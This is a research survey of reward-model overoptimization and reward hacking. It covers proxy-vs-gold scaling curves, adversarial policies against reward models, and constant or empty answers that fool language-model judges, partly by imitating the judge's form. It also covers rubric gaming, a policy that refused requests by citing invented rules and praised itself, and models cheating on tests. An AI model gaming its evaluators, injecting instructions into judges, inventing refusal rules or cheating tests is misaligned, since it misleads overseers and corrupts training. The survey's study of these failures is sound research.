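The theorems about imperfect reward functions don't establish how much true value a policy loses in practice, or how long it can train before losing any. Measuring this requires a true value for every output that training produces, and human ratings are too expensive at that scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and several later experiments use the same design.

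### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of answers from a language model, and they labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score during optimization.

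The gold score first rose and then fell. One formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, fit the best-of-n results, and another fit the reinforcement learning results. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Search method | Gold score | Peak | Back at the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | at 4 times the peak's KL divergence |
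| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

The constant α sets the initial rise, and β sets how soon the curve turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Mroueh's bound on the true gain from KL-penalized training has the shape of the best-of-n curve, but the measured curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly.

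Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, which makes the peak very sensitive to β. If α were 1, for example, lowering β from 1/3 to 1/4 would move the peak from 55 nats to about 400. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

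More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

Independent normal noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Even if the noise varied as much as the gold score, the gold score would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that large errors tend to occur on bad outputs.

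The gold model and the proxies are similar networks, so they may overrate the same outputs. If they do, the gold score doesn't fall when the policy finds those outputs, and the experiment can't detect the error. It also leaves out mistakes that human raters would make.

### What later work changed

Some newer training methods adjust the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not remove the overoptimization.

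Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt, a policy with a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons can gain at most

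σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The term with K matches Mroueh's bound. The other term applies the earlier limit for the best of N normal draws, with N as the number of compared answers that suit the prompt, which is at most about 2pM. Even if every compared answer suits the prompt, increasing the KL budget beyond 7.1 nats does not raise this limit with 600 comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, that threshold rises only to 13.3 nats.

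To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then searched against them using best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57% for M. When the labels were noisy, ln M fit slightly better than √(ln M). The evidence that the peak score grows slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

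The theory predicts that true value will plateau rather than fall, because its proxy assigns each answer the expected true value given the comparisons. A higher proxy score therefore never means a lower true value on average. Real reward models also score answers unlike any they were trained on, and those scores can be too high. The experiments did not train a policy or use human labels.

### Training a policy to find overrated outputs

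An ordinary policy finds a reward model's errors only if they raise its score. The adversarial policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained, which wrote the unpunctuated answers, earned its reward specifically for finding errors. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second reward model, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If R₁ is above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the policy's reward is

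R₁ − λR₂,

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise, the policy gets a lower reward than any answer above the threshold would earn.

The large λ rewards the policy much more for lowering the second score than for raising an already high first score. With equal weights, the policy could end up producing good answers that one model scores higher than the other does. In a test with a gold model, an attack counted as a success if R₁ was above average and the gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Switching to equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

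The two reward models in that test differed only in the random order of their training data. Even so, the adversarial policy succeeded on all held-out prompts. A policy trained normally, but for three times the optimal duration, succeeded on 1.3%. Replacing words with synonyms never succeeded.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large public reward models and asked four people to compare about 50 pairs of answers per method. The table shows how often people disagreed with the reward model's ranking.

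| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The last column shows that a search can reach bad outputs that these models overrate. It doesn't show that ordinary training will find them, because the adversarial policy gets most of its reward from the second model's low score. The middle column is closer to what happens when a search aims only for a high score. The policies that trained too long often still wrote good answers, with minor faults such as excessive formatting.

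Attacks on one large model seldom worked on another. This is weak evidence of how many errors the models share, because the search penalizes any output that the second model also rates highly.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an adversarial answer marked as rejected. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. In training on real preference data, policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model.

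The gain was mostly in stability, and the best score a policy reached during training rose only slightly in the gold-model test. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The attack failed after two rounds, but many errors may remain, because the search can't find outputs that both of its reward models overrate.

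### Rewriting and editing ordinary answers

Other experiments modify existing answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect which one is better. Some changes add quotation marks, typing errors or spaces around punctuation. Others paraphrase the text or shorten the variable names in a program. The researchers did not search for versions that would fool a particular model.

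All ten reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, and some changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always presents its result in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. At least one reward model evidently relied on the format to recognize the correct solution.

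Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and a paraphrase of that answer. The table compares accuracy before and after the changes.

| Type of question | Standard training | Training with the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
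| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced every loss of accuracy, including those from changes that were not paraphrases, but the penalized model was less accurate on the original pairs. When Wu and colleagues used each model to select or train on the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the results from the penalized model in up to 59% of cases.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used a search to choose edits to the text. They tested reward models alongside rerankers, which sort search results by relevance to a query, because both score text. The search started from a rejected answer or an irrelevant passage and ran for up to 512 rounds of edits, scoring 256 candidates in each round. It succeeded if the rejected answer outscored the preferred one, or if the irrelevant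 passage ranked first.

They also inserted random sentences into good texts, without a search, and counted any rise in score as a success. The table gives success rates before and after a combination of four kinds of adversarial training.

| Change to the text | Reranker, before → after | Reward model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 94% → 81% | 93% → 63% |
| Word swaps guided by the gradient | 98% → 95% | 95% → 65% |
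| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 94% → 92% | 99% → 97% |
| Unrelated sentence | 21% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

Before adversarial training, swaps suggested by a language model overturned the reward model's ranking after 49 rounds on average, compared with 94 rounds for swaps guided by the gradient. The suggested swaps don't require access to the reward model's weights. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the effect of inserted sentences but barely reduced the success of the suggested swaps, though they then took 83 rounds.

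The success rates may overstate the number of errors. They are accurate only if each rejected answer is still the worse one after dozens of plausible word changes, some of which could have corrected a mistake in it.

Training on paraphrases alone had almost no effect on these searches, which still succeeded 94% of the time with gradient-guided swaps and 99% with suggested swaps. A similar penalty had roughly halved the losses on chat questions in Wu and colleagues' tests, which involved no search. Making errors less common under fixed changes therefore doesn't stop a search from finding the ones that remain.

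The adversarially trained reward models still produced slightly better policies. A language-model judge preferred answers from these policies in about 46% of comparisons and answers from policies trained on an ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The rest were ties. The policies from the adversarially trained reward models also stayed closer to the reference policy.

### Ensembles and fragile rankings

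Another defence is to leave each reward model as it is and trust its scores less when they look unreliable. One version trains several reward models, averages their scores and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the penalty is the standard deviation, and one of three models overrates an answer by 6 points while the others judge it correctly. The average is 2 points too high, but the penalty is 2.8 points, which removes the advantage. If all three overrate the answer by 2 points, the average is still 2 points too high, but the penalty is zero because the models agree.

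Shared errors of this kind do occur. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that policies still exploit irrelevant features when every member of an ensemble rewards them. The theorem on shared perturbations doesn't predict this, because a perturbation can be shared across models without producing the same mistake in each.

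Disagreement between reward models can also be uninformative when their errors are not shared. Bukharin and colleagues measured disagreement as the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ and compared it with the gold score. For ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so penalizing disagreement would mostly add noise. For adversarial answers it was −0.70, but the adversarial policy had been trained to maximize that same difference. They read earlier studies as showing that ensembles slow overoptimization but don't prevent it.

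Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble penalty with a method that needs only one reward model. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. An error in the score does the most direct damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average. The method therefore measures the smallest change to the reward model that would move the answer to the other side.

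A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. Let A be the answer's score minus the group average, and let D be the distance between the answer's features and the group's average features. The smallest change to the last layer's weights that reverses the sign of A has length

Δ = |A|/D.

The method multiplies each answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. If two answers are both 0.5 points above average and have feature distances of 1 and 5, their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the first answer keeps 60% of its influence. The second answer's influence is multiplied by −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

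The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's output to a human-written one. The ensemble had three members, each smaller than the single reward model, so that their combined size was comparable to that of the single model.

| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble penalty | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 16% | 21% | 6% | 60% |
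| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27% | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25% | 64% | 38% | 72% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% | 27% | 38% | 49% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | 42% | 47% | 51% |

The ensemble penalty did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tasks and better on both instruction tasks. In the first row, it still did worse with larger ensemble members. Most of the ensemble results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

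The new method did much better than ordinary training where the reward model was weakest, but made little difference for the larger summary models. In the second row, a rival method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78%. The new method still needs a KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed under both ordinary training and the new method when the penalty was very small.

### Errors near ordinary outputs and errors far from them

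The rewrites and edits produce errors by changing an ordinary answer. In their searches, Tamber and colleagues could edit almost every rejected answer until the reward model preferred it, which resembles the conclusion of the theorems about error regions. But nobody has measured concentration for text, and a trained network's errors can lie closer to ordinary inputs than concentration requires. The experiments therefore support the theorems' conclusion for text, but they don't show that concentration explains it.

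"Near" is also imprecise here, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning but may replace most of the words, so it can be far away in Hamming distance. These searches also give little support to the proofs about random networks. Those proofs depend on a single gradient step being unusually effective, but here a language model's suggestions worked faster than the gradient.

The fall in gold score during long training is a different kind of failure. Ono and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current outputs. Under ordinary training, accuracy dropped towards 50% as the KL divergence grew, while their method kept it at about 60%. This drop fits the worst-case results on coverage and low average error, and shows that the kind of failure they allow does happen. Neither those results nor the measurements require the policy's outputs to be close to ordinary ones.

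Some of the adversarial policy's outputs are harder to classify. An answer that only repeats the prompt is far from any ordinary answer. An answer without punctuation might be an ordinary one with its punctuation removed, which could mean about 100 changes in a text of 1,000 tokens. Bukharin and colleagues call all of these outputs "out-of-distribution", but they test for this by measuring disagreement between reward models, not distance from ordinary answers.

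The two kinds of error may also overlap. Ono and colleagues found that answers with a small Δ, which their method discounts because of possible errors in the weights, were also more likely to switch sides when they added noise to the token vectors. The rank correlation between Δ and stability was 0.67.

### Where ordinary training stopped

Ordinary training often leaves a policy better than it started. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, the judge preferred policies trained on an ordinary reward model over the untrained policy, by 56% to 39% with a weak KL penalty and by 53% to 40% with a penalty twice as strong. Ono and colleagues' summary models also ended above their starting points, but both instruction models ended below theirs.

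A policy can finish above its starting point even if training continued after its true value began to fall. The smallest summary model reached its highest gold score at a divergence of about 100 nats and then lost much of the gain, finishing only 5 percentage points above its original win rate. Bukharin and colleagues got the best policy in their gold-model test after 50 steps and continued to 150 to study overoptimization.

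A KL penalty can stop a policy before its gold score falls. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Choosing the right penalty or stopping point requires a measure of true value. Ono and colleagues tuned every method they compared, including their own, by its win rate under the gold model. Outside such experiments, designers would have to get that measure from human raters or another imperfect evaluator.

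## Searches against language-model judges and game-playing networks

Designers who can't afford human raters often use a language-model judge instead, and several public benchmarks rank new models by a judge's verdicts alone. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three of these benchmarks in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, using a program that gives the same answer to every question. On one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compared the constant answer with a real answer to each of 805 questions. A person would never prefer the constant answer, because it ignores the question.

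| Answer | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Constant, praises itself or asks to win | below 1% |
| Constant, imitates the layout of the judge's form | 76.8% |
| The same, with a prefix found by random search | 86.5% |
| Best verified real model at the time | 57.5% |

The imitation worked because the judge treated part of the answer as its own instructions. The search then improved the prefix over 384 rounds, using ten public questions and none from the benchmark. Hiding the exact wording of the judge's form did not stop the attack. With a smaller model as judge, an answer optimized on paraphrased forms still won 92.1% of comparisons on the original form.

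Zheng and colleagues also attached the cheating text to real answers from GPT-3.5, and win rates rose above 90%. A constant answer is far from any ordinary answer, but this version differs from one only by the added text. Since that text doesn't improve the answer, any deserved loss it turns into a win is an error by the judge.

### Empty answers and the size of the judge

Ordinary training can also find empty answers that a judge accepts, even when nobody is looking for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a judge compared each answer with a reference solution and marked it right or wrong. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and announced a solution without giving one, but the judge kept marking them right.

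Zhao and colleagues then had various judges grade ten empty responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to questions from five collections. The table shows how often each judge marked them correct. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one collection.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers marked right, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
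| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Neither a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers nor its size is a good guide to how well it resists empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with people's. The acceptance rate for empty answers rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

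The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes a weakness of this kind to judges that solve the question themselves instead of grading the answer, and says that larger models do this more. If the judge's own solution matches the reference, the judge may mark an empty answer correct. A test by Zhao and colleagues partly supports this explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

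Giving judges more computation had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. This reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a larger judge was about as vulnerable to a search as a smaller one. They used two Llama 3 models as judges, and the larger one agreed with human preferences about as often as GPT-4 did. The hand-written constant answer beat real answers only 2.9% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one. A random search raised these win rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than either Llama model to the hand-written answer, possibly because it follows instructions better, including those hidden in an answer.

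Training a model to judge helped much more than using a larger one. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions to the training data, all marked wrong, and the rate fell to 0.1% without reducing agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts. But they tested this judge on a fixed list of responses and did not search for new ones that would fool it. Tamber and colleagues warn that text-scoring models can appear robust when a search is short and fail when it is longer.

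### A policy that fools the gold judge too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied Gao and colleagues' design to judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to predict its scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

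For every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge, the gold judge's score eventually fell while the training score approached the maximum. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score by the end |
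|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | high |

The judges in the last two rows solved the problem according to these scores, but the outputs showed that the most successful policy had learned a trick. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused requests by citing an invented rule that forbade them, then praised its own answer. It did this consistently in the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick, but the judge still gave the refusals high scores.

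The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar trick to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts.

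Errors shared with the gold model were only a possibility in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they occurred here. The training judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning and probably some of its blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool the training judges also fooled the gold judge.

The length of the judge's reasoning also affected gold scores. They fell more severely with judges that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring than with judges that wrote about 200, and were highest with judges that wrote about 980. Since the highest scores came from invented refusals, this is not evidence that longer reasoning makes a judge more robust.

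### Flaws that training finds and flaws that it misses

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how a policy discovers a judge's flaw by planting flaws deliberately. One judge scored each answer normally, and this score served as the measure of quality. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Four such flaws were planted, one at a time, in two tasks.

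The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In the instruction-following task, the chosen words were slightly more common in good answers, and exploitation began at step 116. It began at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also makes a feature of good answers more frequent, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus.

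In the other two settings, exploitation never began. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the time allowed. This fits the earlier calculation of how hard it is to reach rare outputs.

The damage could be large. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, training without a planted flaw raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with one, a bonus for self-praise, lowered it to 36.1.

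### When a rubric guides the judge

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the maximum daily dose", written for a particular question. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of those criteria's weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to separate the judge's errors from omissions in the criteria.

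Policies were trained with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, and three leading models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 steps, the evaluation measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three checkers rejected, weighted by importance.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
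| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The stronger judge therefore resisted ordinary training much better, although the two judges differ in more than size. It made about a seventh as many errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of errors, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer left unstated, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic.

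The strong judge did not prevent losses caused by the rubric itself. The three checkers preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The trained answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalizing content that should be left out.

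This is closer than a reward model to the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where optimizing a proxy sacrifices whatever the proxy omits. The lost qualities also compete with the rewarded one, since listing more facts makes an answer longer and creates more chances for error.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't require another judge. They show the policy the rubric, collect the answers it writes, and measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The method can't detect omissions in the rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the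 rubric.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a stronger Claude model as the gold judge. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score reached 72%. They randomly removed 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step so that a policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. On science questions, this reduced the fall in gold score from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4 points, respectively. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts.

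Another approach uses no written criteria. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to distinguish the policy's answers from reference answers, and keeps training the judge as the policy changes. The judge's verdict was the only reward, yet in arithmetic, code and chemistry the policies did at least as well as those trained with automatic correctness checks. The judge's capacity and its continued training both mattered.

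### Go programs that lose to weaker play

A judge's mistakes might show only that it is not a very good judge. Go programs allow a stricter test, because their skill is not in doubt and the rules determine who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a network specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that this adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo and took less than 14% as much computation to train as KataGo did.

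The adversary wins by leading KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. Most famously, it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo evaluates as safe until the adversary captures it. The strategy also works against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

KataGo chooses its moves by searching through positions that could arise later in the game and evaluating them with a neural network. More search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo made up to 10 million evaluations, far more than superhuman play requires. One likely reason is that the search depends on the network's evaluations. If the network keeps misjudging a ring for more moves than the search looks ahead, every line the search explores contains the same mistake.

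In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences:

- training KataGo on hand-made positions that resemble the attack;
- repeatedly training new adversaries and then training KataGo against them;
- replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but new adversaries overcame all three, mostly with further variations on the ring.

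### Why average skill doesn't protect the worst case

A player's rating reflects its results against the opponents it usually meets. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and nothing in that training particularly favored aiming for a ring. Suppose that positions KataGo misjudges arise in one out of every 100,000 games between strong players. Losing all of those games would lower its win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, so its rating would hardly change and training would do little to correct the misjudgment. But an opponent that could steer 97% of its games into such positions would win 97% of them. Similarly, the sphere networks made no errors on millions of random points, but a search still found some.

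The Go attack resembles a policy's search more than a small change to an image, because the adversary plays a whole game that ends in an unusual position rather than altering a few stones in an ordinary one. Its success is therefore not evidence for the theorems about nearby errors. The adversary was also free to play unlike an ordinary opponent, whereas a KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference. But even if only one in 100,000 of the reference's outputs triggered an evaluator error, a policy could produce such outputs every time at a divergence of 11.5 nats, though training might not find them. Ono and colleagues' smallest summary model reached about 100 nats.

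FAR.AI's researchers consider whether these failures reflect a lack of real competence that more general systems would overcome. KataGo, for example, is known to struggle with positions that require careful counting. They find this explanation plausible but are deeply uncertain. They add that people may have comparable weaknesses that are harder to discover, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can yet inspect a brain the way one can a network.

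### Cheating on a test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts involving cheating count as failures, and at over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR cautioned that neither figure is robust.

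A flaw in a test's scoring code differs from an adversarial input to a learned evaluator. Suppose a test accepts any program that prints the right numbers, and a model finds the numbers in a file and prints them. The scoring code worked as written, but its authors forgot to rule out copying. They can find the omission by reading the code, and hiding the file fixes it for every future attempt. By contrast, a language-model judge that accepts an empty answer has misapplied a correct rule. The mistake isn't in any line of code, and retraining the judge on known examples may leave other errors that a new search can find.

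The inevitability theorems are a poor explanation for the copied numbers, because that flaw comes from a missing rule, not from the geometry of high-dimensional inputs. But with either kind of flaw, and whether the scorer is a neural network or a ten-line program, selecting for high scores favours cheating if cheating earns full marks and honest attempts often fail.

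## Whether an evaluator has to be fixed and searched without limit

In most of the experiments above, the evaluator stayed the same while the search ran for as long as the researchers chose. Developers can instead retrain the evaluator, replace it, let it abstain or show it more information, and they can stop the search early. Researchers disagree about how much these changes protect an evaluator that still makes mistakes.

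### Helpers that supply the training signal

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from the helpers that train or check it, such as reward models and judges. The essay argues that training a main system to raise a helper's score makes exploiting the helper part of the training objective. If the helper isn't robust, the main system is likely to exploit it and end up trained for the wrong thing.

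Other helpers don't supply the training signal, which gives the main system less incentive to exploit them. FAR.AI's researchers gave these subjective ratings.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work too complex for them | medium | high | high |
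| Imitating demonstrations | medium | low | low to medium |
| Iterated amplification, in which copies of an imitator tackle harder questions together and a new model imitates the result | high | low | medium |
| Auditing, such as adversarial testing | low | medium | low to medium |

Imitation training only rewards matching the demonstrations, so the closest equivalent to exploitation is overfitting. An audit gives the main system no direct training signal, but it still creates some selection pressure if developers use the verdict to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings. Suppose a bad system has a 1% chance of passing an audit. If developers keep adjusting the training and trying again, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 bad systems passes, even if none of them has any information about the audit.

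FAR.AI's researchers know of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that has withstood a well-resourced attack. They estimate a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. They count the problem as solved as long as nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

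Most of their evidence comes from attackers looking for errors, whereas ordinary training optimizes a policy for a high score. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial policy, for example, fooled its reward model far more often than an ordinary policy that had trained for too long. An evaluator's vulnerability to attack therefore doesn't determine how soon ordinary training will exploit it.

### Retraining on fresh human judgements

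Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the essay that training on human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model. Developers can keep collecting human judgements of the policy's current outputs and retraining the reward model on them. The reward model then has to be accurate only about outputs the policy can reach before the next update. In his view, exploitable errors in the reward model increase the number of human judgements training needs but don't make it fail. He accepts that the people giving the judgements must not be fooled themselves.

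Exploiting an error makes it more common, which helps people find it. Suppose a reward model overrates one output in a thousand, and the policy can move by at most 0.5 nats between updates. Overrated outputs can then rise to at most 13% of the total. If they do, people who label 200 new outputs will see about 25 overrated ones. If they had labeled 200 of the original outputs, they would have had an 82% chance of seeing none.

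Small moves can still add up to a large one. For a Gaussian distribution, a divergence of 0.5 nats is enough to shift the mean by one standard deviation. Ten such shifts in the same direction put the policy ten standard deviations from its starting point, at 50 nats. A reward model trained once would have to be accurate over that whole range, whereas one retrained after every shift only has to be accurate near the current outputs.

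The best-of-n calculations and the overoptimization curves depend on a long search against one fixed evaluator, and retraining removes that condition. The error-region theorem still applies. Each new version of the reward model makes some mistakes, and if the outputs are concentrated, most of them lie close to an output that the model misjudges.

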